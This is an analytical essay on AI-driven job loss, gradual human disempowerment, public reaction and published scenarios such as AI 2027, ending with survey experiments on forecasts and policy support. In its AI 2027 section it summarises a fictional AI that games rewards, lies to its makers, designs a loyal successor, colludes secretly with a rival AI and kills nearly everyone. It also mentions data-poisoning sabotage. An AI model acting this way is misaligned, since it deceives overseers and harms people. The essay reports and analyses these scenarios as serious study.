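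The bigger danger may be that the unemployment rate hardly rises. It counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out anyone who gives up or goes back to college. In the economists' rapid scenario, labor force participation falls to 55% by 2050, but unemployment is only 6%. Politicians who watched the unemployment rate would miss most of the loss. They also couldn't use any jobs figure to detect gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

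### How long the middle might last

Some critics think AI will spread too slowly to cause a crisis of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but other people then have to build products, reorganise their firms and find out where the technology is safe to use. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In a transition that slow, many workers would retire before AI replaced them, and others could move into jobs supervising it.

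Current use of AI supports this view. Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs but was being used for only 33%, according to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026). Slow adoption was also the most common reason economists gave Karger and colleagues for expecting only modest growth.

But slow adoption would only reduce Kinder's problem, not remove it. One occupation can change very fast even when average adoption is slow. Power looms took over most British cotton weaving in about 15 years, while most of the economy still made little use of steam. Employers can also stop hiring before they adopt AI, because they expect it to do the job soon. And extra time helps only if people use it, which American states failed to do for decades with workmen's compensation.

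Other people expect partial automation to pass too quickly to matter much. If AI can do research on AI, it might go from replacing a junior programmer to replacing nearly everyone in only a few years. While AI does half of a job, the person doing the rest may become more valuable, but that protection ends when AI can do the whole job. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity after human-level AI grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income. On this view, there is little point in retraining a paralegal for work that AI will be able to do before she finishes training, and governments should prepare to tax the surplus and share it.

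One example in Kinder's essay supports this view. The engineer who took up driving for Uber now faces competition from self-driving taxis. Her airport example is the best argument against the view, because robots would have to become cheap and reliable in thousands of different settings. Economists thought rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely, but they answered before AI made large gains on unfamiliar puzzles in the summer of 2026, and might now think it more likely.

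Even a few years of partial automation would be a long time for people who lose their jobs. In "A Medium Scenario", unemployment rises from 6% to 25% in about three years. Few households could live on their savings for that long, and unemployment insurance in most states runs out after six months. Income support that starts quickly and requires no proof of what caused the job loss would help whether AI spreads slowly or fast. A two-year training course is much riskier, because it helps only if the job it prepares people for still exists when they finish.

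## Gradual loss of human influence and the public's reaction to it

Income support would replace displaced workers' wages, but not the influence that came with their jobs. They could no longer strike, and the government would be paying them instead of taxing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose its influence in a similar way, which they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, if employers, officials and customers each handed tasks to AI because it did them better or more cheaply.

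People control institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because economies, armies and governments cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests. If AI could replace people in these roles, people would still have the vote, but a government could ignore them with far fewer consequences.

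### The economy, the state and culture

Firms need workers and customers. They lose skilled staff if they treat them badly, and they go bankrupt if they make things nobody wants. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and firms would produce what the AI's owners wanted to buy. Even the owners might lose control, because a firm that waited for a person to approve each investment would lose business to faster rivals.

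Britain's landowners are a partial precedent. They dominated Parliament when the Industrial Revolution began, but their share of national income shrank as other people gained most of the new wealth. Most stayed rich, however, so they lost influence without becoming helpless.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Several oil-rich states already give their people little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even if a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Governments also need people in order to use force. The soldiers Britain sent against the Luddites could in principle have refused to fire, but automated police might not refuse such an order.

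Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an idea that badly harmed its followers tended to spread less. AI can now produce songs, news and companionship in huge quantities, and companies can promote whatever holds attention. The worry is that culture could then change in ways that exploit human weaknesses and benefit nobody.

People can usually repair a loss in one of these areas by using their power in another, as when voters make a government regulate employers. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder because companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would lead to policies that make the companies even richer.

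Some critics accept that ordinary people could lose their bargaining power but expect a small group to gain it, since someone would still own the machines and give the orders. That seems at least as likely as everyone losing control. Most of the public would lose about as much either way.

### Evidence from individual conversations

Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment across a whole society, but there is some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

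The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked for dozens of romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word, and a few later regretted it.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore weaken its users' judgement while pleasing them. However, the increase may only reflect a change in who rated conversations, and the researchers seldom knew what people did afterwards. Two of the researchers had also helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

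Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who uses satellite navigation and cannot steer by the stars still gets where she wants to go. Their results are weak evidence about the future of states and economies, but they show that people can like exchanges that put their independence at risk.

### Accumulating harms that end in collapse

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, society could keep functioning while people had no say in how it was run. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), describes a violent ending instead. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one superhuman system suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock destroys it.

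Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

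Any one of these problems might be manageable alone. A society with trusted news and healthy public finances could get through a long blackout, but this society has neither.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. The scenario's explanation of why survivors could never rebuild is much weaker than its explanation of how a collapse could begin.

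The two accounts also imply different preparations. Backup power and emergency supplies would help in a sudden collapse, but they would do almost nothing to keep a government answerable to people it no longer needed. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share their data, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. That could help with both problems if those bodies knew what to measure.

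### Why the loss is hard to notice

An office that decides disability claims might start by using AI to summarise the files, so that claimants get an answer in days instead of months. Later the AI recommends decisions, and the clerks agree with nearly all of them. The office stops replacing clerks who retire. After ten years nobody there can decide a claim without the system, and if voters wanted people to make the decisions again, the office would need years to train them. Claimants benefited at every step, so there was never an obvious time to object.

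*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a similar spiral.

This 2026 paper describes a spiral in which officials come to see human deliberation as slow and delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results, although they keep their votes and formal authority. An office could avoid this by having its clerks decide one claim in ten by hand to stay in practice, but that costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong.

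Relying on AI is therefore different from losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two measures, both between 0 and 1. H is how much influence people have at a given time, and Q is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently once a hazardous process has begun. If H is 0.2 and Q is 0.9, people have little influence now but will probably regain it, whereas if H is 0.8 and Q is 0.3, they have plenty now but will probably lose it for good. A poll asking people whether they feel in control could detect a low H but not a low Q.

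Nobody knows at what point a gradual loss of human control becomes irreversible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority, and lists finding such thresholds among the unsolved research problems.

AI companies may also have little reason to look for them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit suggests that engaging deeply with the argument is not in the leading laboratories' interest. Their founders worried about technical dangers and planned for them, and it is unclear how much a laboratory could do about the wider economy.

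### Dependence and the cost of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they decided to. Most are technical, such as the spread of untracked computer chips, but one is society's dependence on AI together with public support for developing it. Barnett rates this combination as difficult to reverse, and thinks that dependence and the political influence of AI companies make each other worse.

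As people use AI more at work and at home, they see more clearly what they would lose by restraining it. Investors have built data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Patients may hope for new treatments, and some users will have grown fond of an AI companion. Companies can also win support by promising benefits that do not exist yet. Barnett accepts that job losses or criminal use of AI could turn the public against it, and he has no polling to show which effect would be larger.

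His solution is to restrict the training of new models above a certain size while letting people go on using existing ones. A hospital could keep its diagnostic software, so voters would give up only future improvements. But this works only if governments act before anyone builds a model too dangerous to use freely. After that, they would also have to monitor how people used AI. If they could not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off AI chips, and the hospital would lose its software.

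Barnett therefore advises governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring tools now, since there may be no clear warning before it is too late. This is sensible if the early measures are as cheap as he expects. But a freeze on training would not by itself stop gradual disempowerment, because the office in the example could keep replacing its clerks with a model it already had.

### Jedlička's objection

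Jedlička thinks that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts leave out the public's reaction. He says they describe a mostly passive society and include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm leads to more harm. Societies also have balancing feedback, in which a harm prompts a response that counteracts it. If AI destroys jobs, for instance, angry voters may elect a government that limits its use.

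People respond to what they believe AI is doing (the Thomas theorem), and they disagree about that more than they did about most earlier machines. Some already credit AI with feelings or superhuman intelligence, and public figures describe it as a route to either abundance or extinction. When people believe the stakes are that high, even a small event could provoke a strong reaction.

Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and local campaigns have opposed data centres. Some activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Like Kinder, Jedlička thinks professionals may resist more effectively than earlier displaced workers did. He also expects a countermovement, in which people whose jobs or businesses depend on AI could become "AI-loyalists" and defend it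 against "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their livelihoods.

Early decisions can be hard to undo, an effect known as lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, and the choice shaped railways long afterwards. Decisions about who may download a model, or what data companies train it on, could last in the same way. Lock-in can protect a good rule as well as a bad one, so it does not clearly favour either side of the argument.

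AI will also spread unevenly across countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Jedlička considers this a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be global. A country that kept people in charge would show others that it was possible, unless competition forced it to give up.

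His last two mechanisms are psychological and have opposite effects. People can become attached to machines that respond to them. In a study he cites by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and the robots comforted them when their mothers were away. The other mechanism is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A teenager whose AI tutor reports on her to her parents may grow up wanting strict limits on AI, while her brother may prefer its company to that of other people.

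### The social singularity

Writers on superhuman AI often use "singularity" for the point when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. They usually assume that social upheaval would come at the same time or later. Jedlička thinks it could come first. In his "social singularity", people expect the technological singularity so strongly that their response changes how AI develops or how governments control it.

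Suppose a government becomes convinced that a company will build superhuman AI within a year. It seizes the company's data centres, a rival government does the same, and crowds demand that both shut them down. All of this could happen even if the company was nowhere near succeeding. The reaction to the forecast might prevent the AI from being built, or the developers might carry on regardless.

Jedlička excludes ordinary protests and regulatory delays from the social singularity, but does not say how large a response must be to count. He also allows that expectations might speed up AI development, in which case the investors now paying for enormous data centres could already have started a social singularity. The idea is a useful reminder that unrest might come before the most advanced systems, but it is too vague to help much in predicting when.

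### Which reactions would help

Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept a large loss of power quietly, but the accounts he criticises portray them as less passive than he suggests. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, though she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. So they disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether resistance would work.

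British history offers some evidence that public protest can work and some that it can fail. The Swing riots may have helped to pass the Reform Act. But while Parliament protected mill workers, whom factories needed, it did very little for handloom weavers, whom hardly anyone needed by the 1840s. If AI made most workers as dispensable as the weavers, their protests might achieve just as little. This suggests that the public is most likely to keep its influence if it acts while employers and governments still depend on people.

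A strike by workers whom AI cannot yet replace could slow the loss of human influence, especially if it won lasting rules. A law giving claimants the right to have a trained official review a decision could also slow it. Spreading ownership of AI companies widely would give people an income that no government could easily withdraw. These measures would leave people with some power after the protest ends.

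Other reactions could make things worse. Sabotage would give governments a reason to expand surveillance, and frequent strikes might persuade employers to automate sooner. If one country restricted AI out of fear and its rival did not, the first might later abandon its limits and rush to catch up. Even a generous universal income could make people more dependent on the state if they had no other way to put pressure on it. Attachment to AI companions might create a large group of voters who opposed any restriction.

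Some future events would help to show which account is closer to the truth:

| What to watch | Result that would support Kulveit and colleagues | Result that would support Jedlička |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI won by unions or voters | They lapse as AI improves | They last and change how firms use AI |
| Governments that collect less tax from wages | They pay less attention to voters | They remain as responsive as before |
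| Countries with strict AI laws | They drop them to keep up with rivals | They keep them and still prosper |
| Attempts to give work back to people | They are rare or fail | They succeed after public pressure |

A few years without unrest would be weak evidence against Jedlička, who accepts that human influence could decline smoothly for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. A large protest that the government ignored would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either. A more informative test would be whether people could take back a task from AI after deciding to. Governments could try this now, on a small scale, by switching off the AI in a benefits office for a week and counting how many claims the staff could still decide.

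## Two widely read scenarios: AI 2027 and the 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

How people react to AI depends partly on what they expect it to do, and some of the most vivid expectations come from stories set a few years ahead. Two of these stories reached very large audiences. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has one ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. The vice president of the United States read it. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", published in February 2026, describes a crash that happens because AI works as well as investors hoped. The story's publication may have helped push down share prices.

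### How AI 2027 was made

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable. Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast in 2021, correctly predicting training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports.

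The authors drafted AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They ran about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The story mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026. The authors were much less certain about what came after that, because they expected AI to start speeding up AI research.

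In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that adding detail to a forecast gives people something specific to examine but makes the forecast less likely to be right. For example, a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

### The story and its two endings

In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI model to help build the next. By June 2027 its research moves ten times as fast as it would without AI, and by September about 50 times as fast. China steals one of the models and stays a few months behind.

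| Date in the story | What AI can do | Public and government reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Much of a junior programmer's work | 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| March 2027 | Program better than any person | Very few people outside OpenBrain know |
| July 2027 | Most remote office work, in a cheap public version | 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain |
| September 2027 | AI research, better than any person | OpenBrain's safety team suspects that the AI is working against it |
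| October 2027 | The same | A leaked memo causes a backlash, and the government takes a share in running OpenBrain |

In AI 2027, the AI turns against its makers because of how they trained it. They rewarded answers that looked honest and successful, but outside a few areas they could not check whether the answers really were. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

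In the "race" ending, the committee carries on for fear of losing to China. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, wins the trust of officials and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese rival. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch the AI lying, shut it down and build safer models whose reasoning they can read. Within a few years, many diseases are curable and generous basic incomes have ended poverty. A tiny group still controls the AI, and a world government answers to the United States.

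Both endings in *AI 2027* skip most of the problem of public readiness. In nearly identical passages, superhuman AI advises the government so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. Before then, the government offers some job training, unemployment insurance and payments like those made during the COVID pandemic, but there is little about whether these measures work. *AI 2027* is meant to forecast AI, and in its story superhuman AI arrives only months after the first large job losses. A reader who expects the transition to take ten years will find little about how to get through it.

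The choice between the endings is also up to about ten people. The public can frighten them into slowing down but has almost no other role.

### A reader in the White House

In a May 2025 interview with Douthat, *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Vice President JD Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

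His answer shows that readers can draw opposite lessons from the same story. One reader might conclude that the race with China kills everyone. Another might notice that even in the hopeful ending, the president seizes rival companies' computing power and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose".

Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read *AI 2027*, but does not connect it to any decision. More than a year after his interview, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. That makes a large early effect on policy unlikely, though officials can act on what they read without saying so.

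*AI 2027* was presented as a forecast, not a recommendation. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others did make a recommendation, proposing that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify, so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040. Under the plan, AI companies would share everything except the models themselves, so outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

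### How the forecasts have fared

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded, concludes that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
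| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions by category. Averaging them individually gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The authors preferred the category average, which made their forecast look worse. They also thought most of their unmeasured predictions were on pace, but admitted that some of these were already true when they published.

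The result for METR's measure of task length is harder to interpret. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the AI 2027 website, which was drawn incorrectly.

*AI 2027* scored worst, at 17%, on how much AI was speeding up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the scenario's authors decided that their starting estimate had been too high. When an outside reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts singled out the score, one of the graders replied that it mostly reflected this correction. By then, revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than it had been in February.

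The 65% figure can be turned into new dates. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after it:

start: 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

end: 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved this forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. A delay of two or three years matters much more to a forecaster's reputation than to a legislature that would need most of that time to pass a law.

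### The cost of putting a date in the title

Lifland told AXRP that when work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would advance as fast as in the story. By the time it was published, he and his co-authors thought it would probably take somewhat longer. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it would probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of arrival in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 21%. The median, the year by which the chance passes 50%, is 2030.

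Hardly any of this appeared in the headlines. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In November 2025, when many people already knew the project only by its title, the authors added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

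Naming a specific year draws attention to a forecast and lets people check it, but it also lets critics declare the forecast false once the year has passed. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by Christmas 2027, and its writer expects to gloat about it then. By the *AI 2027* authors' own estimates at publication, he was more likely than not to be right about the date. People who remember only the date may then dismiss the rest of the warning, including the parts about lying and secrecy, which do not depend on the year. *AI 2027* anticipates this reaction in its race ending, where safety researchers are mocked in 2028 after several predicted disasters fail to occur, and the real disaster comes two years later.

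A more serious criticism is about the reasoning behind the date. AI 2027 forecast that by March 2027 AI could do programming tasks that take a person years. If the length of the tasks AI could do had kept doubling every four months, it would have grown 64-fold in two years. To reach even a one-year task, or about 2,000 working hours, AI would have needed to manage 31-hour tasks in March 2025. Even at the faster pace METR measured later, it would have needed to manage tasks of about seven hours. GPT-5, released that August, succeeded only half the time on tasks of about three and a half hours. The forecast therefore needed the doubling to keep speeding up.

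In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that there was little evidence for such a curve, and that it produced early dates almost regardless of where it started. The AI 2027 team revised its model in July, moving its median back by a year and a half, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The team had reason to expect acceleration, since AI that helps with research should make the next model arrive sooner. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the team's own assessment, suggests that this help was smaller than the team had assumed. One reader of that assessment also doubted that success at separate programming tasks shows when AI could take over software engineering as a whole.

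The published corrections to AI 2027 are a good reason to trust its forecasters more than those who never check their predictions. The corrections probably do little for trust among the wider public, who are more likely to notice that the predicted date has moved.

### The spiral in "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah, who works in technology investing, wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) for investors. They published the essay on 22 February 2026 as a memo from June 2028, and said it was a scenario, not a prediction. By June 2028 in the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its peak, according to Baseline Crypto's *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*.

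The crisis begins when companies replace well-paid office workers with AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales. Those companies protect their profits by cutting costs, which is easiest to do by buying more AI and laying off more people. The laid-off workers can no longer pay their large mortgages, so lenders get into trouble too.

"The Triple Revolution" similarly argued in 1964 that machines would destroy the incomes that paid for what the machines made. Citrini and Shah added that falling sales would drive companies to automate faster.

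Whether the losses spiral out of control depends on the size of each round. Suppose companies lay off workers who earned 100 in total, and those workers cut their spending by 80. If companies then cut wages by half of whatever sales they lose, the second round of layoffs costs workers 40, the third 16, and so on:

total wages lost = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 167

The damage is two-thirds larger than the first layoffs, but it stops growing. It would keep growing if companies cut wages by more than 125 for every 100 of lost sales. Steady improvement in AI could also keep it growing by starting new rounds of layoffs before the old ones had faded.

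### Did a story move the market?

The essay drew more than 20 million views on X. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" was only part of the reason share prices fell. Investors had already sold shares in several waves over the previous year, because they feared cheaper Chinese competitors or thought AI companies were overvalued. The essay also came out on a Sunday, when American exchanges were closed. Monday morning's prices reflected it along with any other news since Friday, so even minute-by-minute trading data could not isolate its effect. A better test would compare companies that the essay named with similar companies that it did not. Unusually large falls among the named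 companies would be fairly strong evidence that the essay had an effect, unless they had other bad news that weekend.

If the essay did contribute, it may have done so without giving investors any new information. A trader who was not worried by it might still have sold on Monday because he expected other people to be worried. Share prices are therefore among the things a self-fulfilling prophecy can change fastest. Layoffs and falling consumer spending would take much longer to appear, and a few days of selling is not evidence of whether they will.

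### The economists' reply

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It argued that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The usual economic objection to a spiral of this kind is that the wages companies save go to shareholders as profits, to customers as lower prices, or to the firms that supply the AI, and some of this money gets spent. In the example above, if the recipients spent an extra 50, total spending would fall by only 30 in the first round, and the final loss of wages would be about 118 instead of 167. This extra spending weakens the spiral but does not remove it, because shareholders tend to be rich and to save much of what they receive.

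Replacing workers could also become more expensive as more companies tried it. Their demand for computing power would raise its price until some people were again cheaper to employ than AI. This would protect jobs only while chips and electricity were scarce.

Governments could also respond. The central bank can cut interest rates, and Congress can cut taxes, as it did in 1964, or send out cheques, as it did in 2020. Their ability to respond is the best reason to doubt a collapse within two years, although extra spending creates jobs only if companies still need people to meet the demand.

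The economists surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago gave a median forecast of 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly, far below the essay's 10.2%. They answered before the essay appeared or around the same time, so it is unlikely to have influenced them much. But a median forecast doesn't rule out an unlikely disaster, and Citrini and Shah were asking investors to prepare for one.

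### What the two stories changed

| | *AI 2027* | "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | AI researchers, journalists and officials | Investors |
| How the harm happens | AI speeds up AI research until people lose control | Layoffs cut spending, which leads to more layoffs |
| Who could prevent it | A few executives and officials | Companies, Congress and the central bank |
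| Clearest sign of an effect | The vice president read it | Share prices fell, perhaps partly because of it |

The Citrini essay has a stronger claim to a measurable effect than *AI 2027*, because investors who believe a story can trade on it the next morning. But investors who sell software shares are trying to avoid losing money, and the sale doesn't show whether they support better unemployment insurance. Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is no better a guide to public opinion, since he is one person and came away worried about China.

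Audience size is weak evidence that either scenario changed public opinion. A view counted on X may mean only that someone scrolled past a post, and people who finish a long essay about AI were probably already worried or curious. Opinion could also have changed after either story for other reasons, such as layoffs at a large company or the release of a new model. To find out whether a forecast changes support for a policy, researchers need to randomly assign who reads it, then ask readers and non-readers the same questions.

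## Experiments on job-loss forecasts and support for policy

In March 2024 two political scientists ran an experiment of this kind: Anil Menon of UC Merced, a campus of the University of California, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace people in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and another by 2060. The fourth group read no date.

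Menon and Zhang then asked everyone when they expected machines to take over their own job and other people's, how worried they were, and which policies they supported. If a danger feels more pressing when it is close, people who read "2026" should have wanted more government help than those who read "2060".

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read a forecast with an earlier date were generally no more concerned about job loss, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had not, but the same views on policy.

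### Which date worried people most

Summaries of this experiment disagree about how the forecasts affected worry. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

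Saying that only the 2060 date raised worry is different from saying that it raised worry more than the 2026 date did. Suppose average worry on a 100-point scale is 50 in the group given no date, 52 in the 2026 group and 54 in the 2060 group, and that gaps of up to three points often arise by chance. Only the 2060 group then differs reliably from the group given no date, but the two-point gap between the 2060 and 2026 groups could easily be chance. The abstract makes neither claim, and it is the safest guide to the result.

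Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the 2060 forecast more believable than the 2026 one. This is plausible, but they did not test how much people trusted the forecasts.

The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a date like the one in the title of *AI 2027* will win support for preparation. Still, a short text in a survey is a much weaker stimulus than a long story that a reader has chosen to finish. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion was evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be:

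1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 610 + 0.25 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

Menon and Zhang have good evidence that an early forecast date does not cause a large increase in support for these policies, but they could have missed a rise of three or four points.

### Speeches by an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in October and early November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They first tested what participants knew, offering half a dollar or half a euro for a correct answer to one randomly chosen question. Only 24% knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction. About 12% could estimate the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country to within five, and most people guessed too high. Most participants (66%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

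Most participants then read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. In a control group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

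The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| – United States | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| – Germany | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| – Italy | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |
| Gave job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Was willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

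Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three countries, but responses to this question varied by country. None of the German changes is clearly different from zero. Italians responded strongly to both the balanced and the pessimistic statements, and the fall after the optimistic statement came mostly from Americans. That average fall is also the least certain of the three average changes, because it is not clearly distinguishable from chance in a simpler test that does not adjust for age, job or education.

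The effects were about twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes in a quiz about the statement they had read. Real speeches might therefore have a larger effect on people who listen closely. But careful readers may also differ from other people in how easily they change their minds.

People mostly moved away from their initial view. The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists, and the optimistic statement lowered it among pessimists. Many political messages, by contrast, tend to please supporters and annoy opponents.

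People could also choose any number of nine policies, including a universal income, higher unemployment benefits, a tax on robots and breaking up large technology companies. The content of the statement had much less effect on these choices. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. A politician who warned of mass job losses persuaded more people that something should be done than one who promised a boom, but won no more support for redistribution. However, the pessimistic statement led to more support for a robot tax than the optimistic one did, and the optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for tax credits for innovation by more than three points.

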